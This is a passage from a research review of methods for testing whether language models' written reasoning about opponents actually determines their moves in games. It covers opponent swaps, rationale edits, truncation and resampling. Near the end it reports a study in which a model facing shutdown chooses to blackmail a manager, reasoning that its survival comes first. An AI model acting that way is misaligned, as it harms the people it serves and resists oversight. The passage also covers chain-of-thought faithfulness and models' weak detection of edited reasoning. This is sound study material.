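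For the behaviour half, the program works out how often the player folds, checks, calls, bets, raises or goes all in while each opponent is still in the hand. It then compares these distributions for every pair of opponents with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q* with the midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, this is

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

The adaptation score is the average divergence over all pairs, divided by log 2. It is 0 if the player acts the same way against everyone and 1 if its actions against different opponents never overlap.

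A model that plays identically against everyone but describes its opponents perfectly would score 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A model that adapts as much as the formula allows but never mentions an opponent would also score 0.5. The score doesn't distinguish between these two models, though a researcher would want to know how each one's words differ from its behaviour.

A high score is also harder to reach on the adaptation half than on the text half. Suppose a player folds 80% of the time and calls 20% against one opponent, and folds 40% and calls 60% against another. That is a big adjustment, but the divergence is only 0.12. The text half will therefore tend to contribute more to the combined score. Grok 4's score of 0.46, the highest in the tournament, could come from an adaptation score of 0.12 and a text score of 0.80, or from 0.46 on both.

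Even the behaviour half reflects factors other than adaptation to opponents. A cautious player tends to stay in a hand only with good cards, often after heavy betting. Others may fold more in those hands because of the betting, without considering who is doing it. Several opponents are usually in the hand at once, so the same action counts towards each of them, which makes the distributions look more alike. Publishing the two halves separately, along with the share of described tendencies that match the logs, would be more informative.

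### What consistency cannot show

A mismatch is often more informative than a match. If a seeker predicts left, states that right is its best action and then plays right, the written prediction didn't determine the move as the game's rules require. But if it predicts left and plays left, it may still have chosen the move before making the prediction. Xie and colleagues therefore don't treat agreement between their fields as proof of causal use.

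A seeker that always goes left out of habit could get a perfect score on every check in this section. If it justifies each move by writing "my opponent will go left", and its opponent does always go left, then every forecast is correct, every move is the best response to the forecast, and the seeker wins every round. Its scores would stay perfect for as long as the opponent kept going left.

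## Changing the opponent and watching the move

One match against an opponent who goes right would expose the seeker that always goes left, because it would keep going left even though the best response had changed. Researchers can run this test on any decision by changing only what the prompt tells the model about the opponent. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal state, and it works even on models that give no reasons for their moves.

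An experimenter can change the model's information about its opponent by giving it a description ("your opponent plays at random"), a forecast ("your opponent will go left") or a different record of past moves. A forecast is the easiest to interpret, because the payoffs determine the best response to it. A record is closer to real play, but changing it usually changes the model's own past points too.

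### Choosing decisions that depend on the opponent

A player can do well while ignoring its opponent. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament between 12 programs that draft teams for Heroes of the Storm, a video game in which two teams of five take turns choosing characters, called heroes, before they fight. None of the programs was a language model. One program took the available hero with the highest win rate, subject to a rule that keeps teams balanced, so it could not react to the other team's strengths. Judge models estimated its average chance of winning at 57.8%, fourth of the 12 and 1.1 percentage points behind the leader.

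The test therefore needs opponent-sensitive decisions. A program can find them by working out the best response to opponent A and to opponent B, and keeping only the positions where the two differ. It can also calculate how much a player gains by knowing which opponent it faces:

stake = average payoff from the best response to each opponent − average payoff from the best single move

In the Battle of the Sexes, the best response scores 10 points against a partner who picks football and 7 against one who picks ballet, an average of 8.5. The best single move, football, scores 10 or 0, an average of 5. The stake is the difference between these averages, 3.5 points. In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues printed, the stake was zero.

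Researchers should select the positions before they look at the model's moves. If they kept only positions where the model happened to switch, chance alone would make it look responsive.

### Knowing the opponent's move without using it

Even when the stake is high, a right answer doesn't show that a model reasoned about its opponent if a simple habit leads to the same answer. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated habit from reasoning in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They generated 210 games in which Jev and an opponent, Column, each choose one of three actions at the same time. The input describes Column as rational and aware of all the payoffs.

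These are the payoffs for two of Jev's three actions in one game, with Jev's payoff first.

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z | Jev's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jev plays B** | 54, 21 | 2, 9 | 83, 34 | 46.3 |
| **Jev plays C** | 86, 56 | 85, 0 | 62, 99 | 77.7 |

Column's payoff is highest with Z whatever Jev does, so a rational Column plays Z. Against Z, Jev's payoff is 83 from B, 62 from C and 12 from A, so B is the best response. But C has the highest average payoff across Column's moves, so a player who treats Column's move as random will choose C. Jev gave C a probability of 79% and B 13%. When the researchers added the sentence "Column will play Z", the probability of B rose to 96%.

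Yang and colleagues call a game "misleading" if the action with the highest average payoff is wrong against a rational opponent, and "aligned" if it is right. Their set contained 90 of each, plus 30 games in which one action was best whatever the opponent did. Jev chose correctly in all 30 of those games, and in 77% to 93% of the aligned games, depending on how many steps of reasoning they required. The misleading games show that Jev does not reason about its opponent, though the results from the other games alone might have suggested that it does.

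| What Jev received in the misleading games | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| The payoffs and the description of Column | 33% |
| The same, with an instruction to rule out what Column would never play | 37–38% |
| The same as the first row, with Jev's own forecast added | 94% |
| The same as the first row, with Column's correct move added | 98% |

With three actions, guessing would be right 33% of the time. Yet when the researchers asked Jev in a separate call to predict Column's move, it was right 90% of the time. If Jev had used such a forecast when choosing its own action, it should have done much better in the games where the forecast was right. But it chose correctly in 32% of those games and in 35% of the games where the forecast was wrong.

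Writing the forecast into the input raised Jev's accuracy to 94%. When the forecast was wrong, Jev still played the best response to it in 24 of 26 calls. This is the most direct evidence that the forecast controlled the move, but it is slightly weakened because some of the wrong forecasts had the same best response as the correct one, so those calls can't show which forecast Jev was following. At least 7 of the 24 must have been like this, because only 244 of the 270 forecasts were correct, too few to account for 94% accuracy unless some wrong forecasts also led to the right move.

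The forecasts were also less sophisticated than their 90% accuracy suggests. Jev mostly predicted the action with the highest average payoff for Column. In the 17 games where that rule gives the wrong answer, Jev was right only 55% of the time.

Jev's choices therefore depended on a forecast in its input, but apparently not on the forecast it could have made itself. Similarly, GPT-4 began to alternate only after Akata and colleagues had it predict its partner's move. The Jev experiments lacked a useful comparison in which "plays at random" replaced "rational" in the description of Column, which would have made C the right choice in the example. If Jev had chosen C equally often under both descriptions, the result would have shown directly that it was ignoring them.

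Jev writes no rationale, so these results can show whether it knows and uses a forecast, but not whether what a model writes about its opponent is honest. Yang and colleagues also tested only one version of one model. A model that reasons in writing before it moves could produce a forecast and then use it, just as Jev used its own forecast when given it in a second call.

### Swapping the other team

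Segan and colleagues tested directly whether their drafting programs reacted to the other team. They paused 1,000 drafts just before one of a program's picks and made a second version of each, with the same map, skill level, banned heroes and teammates but newly drawn opponents. Each program picked once in each version.

Neither team can take a hero that the other has already chosen, so a program might switch only because it had to. To exclude these forced changes, the researchers counted a pair only if both picks were available in both versions. Between 706 and 958 of the 1,000 pairs qualified, depending on the program, so the programs' results come from somewhat different sets of drafts.

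To check whether a change made sense, the researchers used a "crossover" score:

crossover = ½ [*c*(*x*₁, *O*₁) − *c*(*x*₂, *O*₁) + *c*(*x*₂, *O*₂) − *c*(*x*₁, *O*₂)]

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the picks against teams *O*₁ and *O*₂, respectively. The counter score *c* measures, in percentage points, how much better a hero does against a team than the heroes' overall win rates predict. Suppose *x*₁ scores +2 against the first team and 0 against the second, while *x*₂ scores −1 and +1. The crossover is ½ (2 + 1 + 1 − 0) = 2, and each hero was the better choice against the team it faced. A hero who does equally well against both teams adds nothing to the crossover. Random changes of pick cancel out on average.

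These are the results for five of the programs, with their average chances of winning in the tournament.

| Program | Picks that changed | Crossover | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, looking for the best next pick | 90% | +0.41 | 51.6% |
| Tree search, looking further ahead | 29% | +0.24 | 58.9% |
| Imitation of human drafters | 42% | +0.05 | 42.0% |
| Greedy search with an older win predictor | 81% | −0.01 | 49.4% |
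| Highest win rate | 0% | 0 | 57.8% |

The program with the older predictor changed 81% of its picks and gained nothing against the new opponents. Counting only how often picks changed would have ranked it among the most responsive players. Tree search changed far fewer picks but gained about 0.8 points per change, compared with 0.45 for the better greedy program.

The same design suits language models. The researcher keeps the position and the legal moves fixed, changes the information about the opponent, and uses the game's payoffs in place of the counter score.

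### Stronger and weaker opponents

A simpler approach is to let a model play whole games against different opponents. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues did this with Rock, Paper, Scissors in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026). The opponents were programs at three levels, each reasoning one step further than the last about what the player would do. With each higher level, GPT-5's average score rose by 0.06 points a round, while human scores fell by 0.03 and a DeepSeek chat model's fell by 0.23.

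GPT-5 clearly coped best, but payoffs measure a response only indirectly. A model can adjust its play and still score lower because the opponent is harder to beat. The histories also diverge after the first few rounds, so the model no longer faces the same decision in each game. For a matched comparison, researchers can save histories from such games and replay single decisions from them.

Sohail and colleagues also used an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played the employee for 150 rounds. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%. When the researchers had the models predict the employer's choice first, these rates rose to 40% and 47%. Payoffs rose as well, from 0.36 to 0.50 points a round for DeepSeek and from 0.37 to 0.56 for GPT-4.1.

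The paper attributes the improvement to better reasoning about the employer's actions. That could be true of GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse than chance, yet both models earned more. A simpler explanation is that the new prompt stopped the models from shirking almost every time. An employee who almost always shirks is easy to catch, so even poor predictions can help if they make the employee less predictable.

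### Telling the model how its opponent thinks

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, changed a single number in the prompt, the opponent's level of reasoning. In one of their games, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. They told the model that a level-0 player always requests 20, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and so on, and then told it which level it was facing.

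Against a level 0 opponent, the best request is 19, which pays 39 with the bonus. Against a level 1 opponent, who requests 19, it is 18. Each extra level lowers the best request by one until it reaches 11, so the researcher can tell from the request whether the model used the opponent's level. Most of the eight models could follow the instruction to fairly deep levels. Since the prompt spelled out the chain of reasoning, this shows that they can use a conjecture about an opponent, but it doesn't show that they would form one themselves.

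The researchers also changed who the opponents were. In another game, 11 players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who starts from 50 and takes two steps of reasoning picks about 22 (50 × ⅔ × ⅔), and one who continues indefinitely picks 0. OpenAI's o3 typically took two steps against humans but picked 0 against experts. Each of the eight models took more steps when told that the other players thought like it did than when told that they were human.

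The opponent's identity therefore affected the move, but perhaps not through a forecast of the opponent's choice. The word "expert" could simply prompt the textbook answer, which is 0. Switching to 0 against copies of itself also gains a model nothing if it predicts that they will all pick the same number as it does. All 11 players would then tie whatever the number was, and the winner would be drawn at random.

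### Changing the payoffs and the names of the moves

A model can also respond to an opponent in the wrong direction. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026), models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against simple programs. One always defected, and another alternated between defecting and cooperating. Neither reacted to the model's moves, so defecting was the best response to both. Yet the models cooperated in about 10% of rounds against the first and typically in 30% to 50% against the second. They didn't know that the second program would never react, so some cooperation was a reasonable experiment, but it lowered their scores.

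The researchers then changed the games, giving the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs of a "stag hunt." The original game has one best action whatever the opponent does, but in a stag hunt it is best to cooperate with a player who cooperates and defect against one who defects. Many models adapted by cooperating more, although some versions of Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained cautious.

The researchers changed Rock, Paper, Scissors by tripling the points at stake when rock meets paper. The equilibrium is then to play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Many models stayed close to an even mix, which would lose an average of two-thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always played paper.

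Renaming the actions should have made no difference, because the payoffs stayed the same. The stronger models were largely unaffected, but Mistral Large became less consistent. Renaming is therefore a useful control in experiments that change the opponent. If new names shift a model's moves as much as a new opponent does, the researcher has little reason to think the model was responding to the opponent.

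### Putting a number on the response

For a single decision, let *P*ₐ(*m*) be the share of replays in which the model plays move *m* against opponent A, and *P*ᵦ(*m*) the share against opponent B. The shift between them is

shift = ½ Σ |*P*ₐ(*m*) − *P*ᵦ(*m*)|

The shift is 0 if the model plays the same mix of moves against both opponents and 1 if the two mixes have no moves in common. A model that goes left 90% of the time against opponent A and 40% of the time against opponent B has a shift of 0.5.

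Some of this shift may be noise. Yang and colleagues found that repeating an identical request changed Jev's probabilities by 0.04 on average and its chosen option in 12% of cases. Small samples add more noise. If a model goes left half the time against everyone, 20 replays against each opponent will still produce an average shift of about 0.13. The remedy is to run a further batch of the same size against the same opponent and subtract the shift between the two identical conditions:

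effect = shift between opponents − shift on plain repetition

A single decision can give a negative effect by chance, so the average over many decisions is the figure to report.

The effect doesn't show whether the move changed for the better, so a second measure is needed. Each replay against A is paired with one against B, and only the pairs in which the move changed are kept. The measure is the share of these pairs in which the move made against B scores higher against B than the move made against A would have. If the opponent has no influence, this share should be about 50%.

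Suppose left is the best response to A and right is the best response to B. The model above goes left against A and right against B in 54% of pairs (0.9 × 0.6), and does the reverse in 4% (0.1 × 0.4). Its move therefore changes in 58% of pairs, and 93% of those changes are towards the new best response. A model that reacts to its opponents but misunderstands them could show the same effect with well under 50% of its changes towards the new best response.

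The margin of error depends mainly on the number of games. Suppose a study has 40 games with five decisions each. Decisions from the same game share a history, so they are not independent. If their effects have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 decisions provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones. Resampling whole games accounts for this. The program draws 40 games at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the decisions from each, and recalculates the average effect. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these averages forms the 95% confidence interval. Yang and colleagues resampled games for the same reason, since each game appeared in three versions with the actions in a different order.

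If the average effect varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error is about 0.09 with 40 games and about 0.05 with 160. Extra replays are more useful for judging individual decisions. The difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of 31 percentage points with 20 replays against each opponent, and 14 points with 100.

The game experiments on Jev cost about 22 cents at the listed price, including the separate forecasts. Testing a model that writes a long rationale before every move would cost far more, so it makes sense to start with many games and few replays, and add replays only where individual decisions matter.

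### Scoring a word list against the moves

Individual decisions do matter when testing a word list. The earlier checks compared keywords with what human readers found in the text, and swapping the opponent lets researchers compare the keywords with what the model did.

In this invented example, a model makes 200 opponent-sensitive decisions, and researchers replay each one 100 times against each of two opponents. They count a decision as responsive if the moves shift towards the new best response by more than random variation between replays can explain, and 80 decisions qualify. The researchers then classify the original rationales in two ways, first by whether they contain the word "opponent" and then by whether they contain a prediction of the opponent's next move.

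| Original rationale | Move responded | Move didn't respond | Share that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contains "opponent"** | 60 | 84 | 42% |
| **Doesn't contain "opponent"** | 20 | 36 | 36% |
| **Predicts a move** | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| **Doesn't predict a move** | 48 | 108 | 31% |

The word "opponent" appears in 72% of the rationales, but only 40% of the decisions responded to the opponent. Among decisions whose rationale contains the word, the share is only slightly higher, at 42%. The gap between rationales with and without the word is 6 points, with a margin of error of at least 15 points, so the true gap could easily be zero.

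An explicit prediction is much more informative, with a precision of 73%. Its recall is only 40%, because 48 of the 80 responsive decisions came with no written prediction. A researcher could reasonably use explicit predictions to find decisions that probably depended on the opponent, but not to estimate how many did.

Sorting decisions into two groups discards information and puts some decisions in the wrong group by chance. An alternative is to compare the average effect for decisions with and without a mention. In either case, it is best to compare decisions with similar stakes, because high stakes could cause both the mentions and the responses.

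Each model needs its own check, as real data show. In the shekel game, the equilibrium strategy uses only requests from 15 to 20. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli searched 500 rationales from each model for the word "Nash", as in Nash equilibrium, and recorded whether the request fell in that range. It did in 96% of the 345 DeepSeek R1 rationales that contained the word, but in only 22% of the 466 from DeepSeek V3. This is a test of consistency, because the researchers compared words with choices rather than with responses to a swap. Still, a word list validated on R1 would have been badly misleading for V3.

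Even if a word list predicted every response, that would not show that the words caused the responses. To test that, researchers have to delete or rewrite the sentences containing those words.

### Responses that need no forecast

Switcher, the imaginary player that reacts only to its own points, would pass an opponent swap based on past moves. Sohail and colleagues tried to separate such players from forecasters by fitting rules to their choices. One rule learned from payoffs and did not represent the opponent. Others tracked the opponent's past choices, or also accounted for how the player's own moves would influence the opponent. With the ordinary prompt, the payoff rule fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best in the inspection game. It still described them poorly, because simulated players following it worked in 66% and 59% of rounds, whereas the real models hardly ever worked. The rule that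 accounts for influence fitted GPT-5 best and reproduced its payoffs, but not how often it switched.

An experiment can separate the two more cleanly by keeping the history fixed and changing the payoffs for the next round. Suppose an opponent has gone left ten times, and the model has scored each time by matching it. The researcher then tells the model that in the next round it will score by choosing the opposite side from its opponent. A model that repeats the move that scored before will go left again, while one that expects the opponent to go left, and uses that expectation, will go right. The researcher should run the same test with an opponent who has always gone right, since a model might choose right for some other reason.

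Swapping the opponent can also change more than the researcher intended. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the letters used to name two actions strongly affected how often a model chose each one. To create opponents with different starting habits, the researchers searched 325 pairs of letters for ones that would make the model open with a given action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. If an opponent swap also alters the labels, the order of the options or the length of the history, any of these could change the model's choice.

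It helps to test several wordings of each description, and to include a change of about the same size that leaves the opponent's play the same, such as a new name. If renaming the opponent produces an effect of 0.20 and replacing it produces 0.25, most of the apparent response probably isn't due to how the opponent plays. It also helps to check the direction in which the moves change. Xie and colleagues found that giving a trained model beliefs from the wrong matches changed some of its moves in hide-and-seek, even though the correct beliefs gave its forecasts no clear advantage.

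An unchanged move is also ambiguous, because the model may not have believed the new description or may have overlooked it in a long prompt. Asking it afterwards what the prompt said about the opponent can rule out the simplest failures. Even then, an unchanged move doesn't establish that the model ignores its opponent in general, because Jev's results suggest that a model that ignores one kind of information about its opponent may respond almost perfectly to another.

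## Editing the rationale and watching the move

To test whether the words in a rationale influence the move, researchers can change the rationale while keeping the prompt the same. They take a saved rationale, edit it, and put it back into the model's context as if the model had just written it. The model then continues from the edited text and picks a move. As Napa, Singh and colleagues point out in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), the leading commercial models don't allow this, so most of the evidence comes from models with downloadable weights.

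After the edit, the researcher can demand a move at once, which measures what the edited text does by itself. If the model writes more before it moves, the result also includes whatever the edit does to the later reasoning. In both cases the effect is a difference in probability:

effect = *P*(move after a control edit) − *P*(move after the edit being tested)

Here "move" means the move that followed the original rationale, and each probability is the fraction of many replays in which the model makes that move. The control edit changes a sentence about something other than the opponent by the same amount. Without this control, the researcher might mistake the disruption caused by any edit for an effect of the words about the opponent.

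The name of the move has to be removed first, because a rationale that ends "so I play column 3" reveals the answer. Parfenova (2026) measured this effect in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*. GPT-4.1-mini explained its moves in 50 chess puzzles, and another model ranked all the legal moves with and without the explanation. GPT-4.1-mini's move ranked first more often with the unedited explanation, by 30 to 50 percentage points depending on the style of explanation. When the names of moves and squares were removed, the increase was 0 to 4 points.

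Most of these edits come from Lanham and colleagues, who in 2023 cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it and replaced it with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra length alone did not explain why reasoning helped. The researchers acknowledged that they had no independent way to know the model's real reasoning and so could not check their tests against it.

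### Deleting and reversing

In an invented penalty game, a model plays the goalkeeper and saves the shot if it dives to the side the striker chooses. Its rationale reads: "This is round eleven of twenty. The striker has gone left slightly more often than right. I expect the next shot to go left, and I want to block it." The researcher has already removed "So I dive left" and replays each version of the rationale 100 times, with the model choosing its move immediately afterward.

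| Edit | Dives left |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Delete "and I want to block it" | 87 |
| Control: delete "This is round eleven of twenty" | 87 |
| Change the forecast from "left" to "right" | 22 |
| Control: change "eleven" to "twelve" | 86 |

Deleting the words about blocking has no measured effect (87% − 87%, with a margin of error of about 9 points). Reversing the forecast has an effect of 64 points (86% − 22%). The word lists printed for Game Reasoning Arena would label this rationale as blocking because it contains "block", which made no difference to the dive. None of the listed words appear in the forecast, which controlled the dive.

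A deletion leaves the prompt and every other sentence in place. If the move changes more often than after the control deletion, the deleted words had an influence. If it doesn't change, the model didn't need those words to choose the same move, but they may still have contributed to the original decision, because the model can form the same forecast again from the striker's record in the prompt without writing it down.

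Some researchers fill the gap to keep the text the same length. The filler has to come from the same game and be true of the position, because irrelevant text can itself affect the result. When Parfenova attached an explanation from a different chess puzzle, the correct move ranked among the top three 16 to 18 percentage points less often for two of the three styles of explanation.

Reversing a forecast tests the effect of its meaning more directly, since nearly all the words stay the same. But the model might just repeat the last side named in the text. Having the model play the striker too is a good check, because a striker who expects the keeper to dive left should shoot right, while a model that only echoes the text would shoot left.

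If the model still covers the left after the researcher changes its forecast from left to right, it may have relied on the striker's record over the edited sentence, which would be sensible if nine shots in ten had gone left. Later sentences can also contradict the new forecast. If the rationale continues "so I should cover the left", the researcher has to remove that too, or have the model rewrite everything after the forecast.

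Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write an estimated chance of winning for several chess moves and then choose one. At first, it chose the move with the highest written estimate in 96% of positions. Further training that rewarded only the right move raised its accuracy from 21% to 53% but reduced how often it followed its own estimates to 72%. When training also rewarded accurate and consistent reasoning, this rose to 98% with the same accuracy. These figures measure consistency, not causal use, but a model that overrides its own estimates in 28% of positions would probably also override many estimates that an experimenter had reversed.

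### Cutting short and rewording

To truncate a rationale, the researcher cuts it off after a certain sentence and asks the model for a move. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the decision develops. Suppose the chance of diving left rises from 55% to 85% once the forecast is included, but hardly changes with neighbouring sentences of similar length, which serve as controls. The forecast then probably caused the rise. If the chance was already 85% before the first sentence, the model didn't need the text to favour that move.

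A strong player may show that flat pattern on every easy decision. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of eight sets of questions.

Truncation can also miss sentences whose influence comes later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It leaned towards 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. In its thirteenth sentence it began to convert the number to decimal instead, which led it to the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer straight after that sentence misses the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. In a game, a sentence such as "Let me check what they can do next" could also have a delayed influence on the move.

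Paraphrasing changes the rationale's words but keeps its meaning. Another model might rewrite "I want to block it" as "I want to get in its way", which leaves no listed keywords and reduces the mention rate for that rationale to zero. If the move stays the same, the keyword was unnecessary, although the idea behind it may have mattered. If the move changes, either the wording mattered or the paraphrase lost some of the meaning. A second paraphrase that keeps the keyword helps distinguish the two.

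Lanham and colleagues reworded models' reasoning with two precautions that also apply to games. The model that did the rewording never saw the question, which made it less likely to add better reasoning. They also reworded only the beginning and had the original model write the rest, because the last sentences nearly always stated the answer. The rewording hardly changed accuracy on almost all the tasks.

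### Letting the model write the replacement

A researcher can also return to the point just before a sentence and have the model continue from there many times, instead of writing a replacement. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times for each sentence in 20 solutions to hard maths problems. They compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a different one. Many replacements just restated the original, so they kept only those that scored as clearly different on a measure of similarity in meaning.

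For a forecast, the researcher can use a simpler filter that keeps only the continuations predicting a different action. The text before the forecast is identical and the model samples the rest at random, so a difference in the moves is an effect of the new sentence, including its effect on what the model writes afterwards. As a control, the researcher can resample a neighbouring sentence that isn't about the opponent.

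In the maths solutions, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than calculations did. Bogdan and colleagues measured this effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a shift in the distribution of answers but not its direction. When a game has only a few possible moves, the difference in each move's probability is easier to interpret.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to decisions. In one scenario, a model handles a company's email, learns that a manager is about to shut it down, and can blackmail him. Its reasoning sometimes contains sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In four models, removing them hardly affected whether the model chose blackmail, even though they look like an obvious motive. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had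 a larger effect.

In another test, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. "So I must block" could easily have just as little effect on the model's move.

Macar and colleagues also found that a model can rebuild a deleted thought a few sentences later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped coming back, and counted the attempts. The survival sentences disappeared after one to four attempts, while plans lasted longer. This matters for opponent modelling because a model that has lost "they will go left" can reread the history and write it again, in which case an unchanged move would show only that the deletion didn't last.

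The drawback is that resampling takes many runs. The maths solutions averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence would take about 14,400 runs for a single solution. Researchers studying opponent reasoning can avoid most of these runs by resampling only the sentences about the opponent and a few control sentences.

### Predicted replies in four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used deletion on four-in-a-row, a game in which models' rationales often predict the opponent's replies. The game is like Connect Four, but the board has four rows and nine columns, and a piece can go on any empty square. In a tournament, 27 models played 1,404 games. Thirteen models provided only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 complete traces from the other 14.

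GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered, the second the replies it expected, the third its answers to those replies, and so on. If a trace reads "If I play (2,4), they can answer at (1,3) or (2,2), or I could play (0,3)", the tree has two branches, and the first has two replies. A person also transcribed 140 of the traces into trees by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75% of cases, and the typical mismatch was a single move.

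A simple search for coordinates did much worse. It found 18.1 per trace, while the person had marked only 6.3 moves as under consideration. The search overcounted because the traces also use coordinates to describe the board.

The researchers then looked for the rule that best predicted each model's move from its tree. All the rules score a board in the same way, mainly by counting each side's unblocked lines. The "myopic" rule scores the board straight after each candidate move. The "full-tree" rule follows the written lines to their ends, assumes that each player picks the best option at every step, and passes the resulting score back to the candidate. The two can disagree, as in this invented case:

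| Candidate | Score straight after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 |

The myopic rule favours A and the full-tree rule favours B. In the experiment, the myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Another rule could give the deeper lines any weight from 0 to 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model. With a more general way of scoring boards, the weight was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may have used their lookahead a little.

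A myopic player doesn't forecast how its opponent will reply, but it can still pay attention to the opponent because the score includes the opponent's lines. Models that gave those lines more weight relative to their own won more games.

#### Pruning the traces

To test whether the text influenced the moves, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, the candidate move it belonged to and how far ahead in the game it went. The models then had to move immediately from the edited trace, with randomness switched off, so each percentage is the share of turns on which the move changed. As a control, Chen and colleagues made the same edit to the longest discussion of a move the model hadn't chosen.

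| Deleted | Discussion of the chosen move | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole discussion | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the model's own move restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. Deleting the whole discussion of the chosen move changed far more moves than the control did, so these traces influenced the moves. But the models still played the original move on 40% to 68% of turns, presumably because the board or the remaining text was enough to lead them to it.

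Restoring the paragraphs about the model's own move brought back most of the choices, and adding those about the opponent's replies changed the result by at most 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that this deeper text has a negligible causal effect.

That conclusion may be too strong. The restored paragraphs can include verdicts such as "this looks strong", which the model may have reached by looking ahead. If so, the lookahead influenced the move through the verdict. Resampling from the point where the lookahead began could reveal this influence, whereas deleting only the lookahead could not, because the verdict stays in place. The restored paragraphs also name the chosen move, so a useful extra control would restore only that name.

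The myopic fit used unedited traces, so it avoids these problems, and it supports the same conclusion. The study covers one game and mostly models from 2025, but it suggests that counting forecasts can mislead. A trace full of lines like "then they would answer at (1,3)" would look like careful opponent modelling to a reader or a judge model, even though those predicted replies may have had little influence on the choice.

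### How an edit can mislead

Text written by hand or taken from elsewhere may be unlike anything the model would have written at that point. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or borrowed from other models or contexts had effects close to zero. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So if reversing the forecast by hand leaves the move unchanged, that is weak evidence that the forecast didn't matter.

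It seems less likely that models notice that their reasoning has been edited. Napa and colleagues told four open reasoning models that someone might have altered their reasoning, then asked them whether anyone had. The models were usually only slightly better than chance, and often no better even when half the reasoning was missing. They were better at finding irrelevant steps that the researchers had inserted. When told that there was one, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions, compared with a few per cent for a deleted or paraphrased step. This is another reason to write control sentences about the game. But a model can also disregard an odd sentence without suspecting tampering.

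Redundant sentences can hide each other's effects. Suppose a rationale contains both "They will go left" and "Left is their usual side". Deleting either one might change nothing because the other remains, while deleting both lowers the chance of the original move by 40 percentage points. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that its own deletion test has this problem, since the steps of a model that reasons by several routes would look "decorative". *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small subset of steps influenced the answers to maths problems, but says its method is approximate and may miss some causal pathways. Researchers can reduce the problem by deleting related sentences both separately and together, and by testing the effect of each one when it is the only sentence in the rationale.

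An influence can also be spread across many sentences, with no single sentence containing it. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each piece into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

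Information about an opponent might influence a rationale in the same way, by affecting which moves the model considers and when it stops checking. If so, deleting every sentence that names the opponent would leave much of the influence in place. The transplant would be a good test for games. The researcher would take a rationale written against opponent A, put it into a prompt with opponent B's history, and see whether the model still plays as it did against A.

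### Making the forecast a separate step

Editing the forecast is much easier if the model produces it in a separate request. A second request then includes the forecast and asks for the move. This lets the researcher replace the forecast without changing anything else, as in the experiments in which Jev nearly always followed a forecast written into its input.

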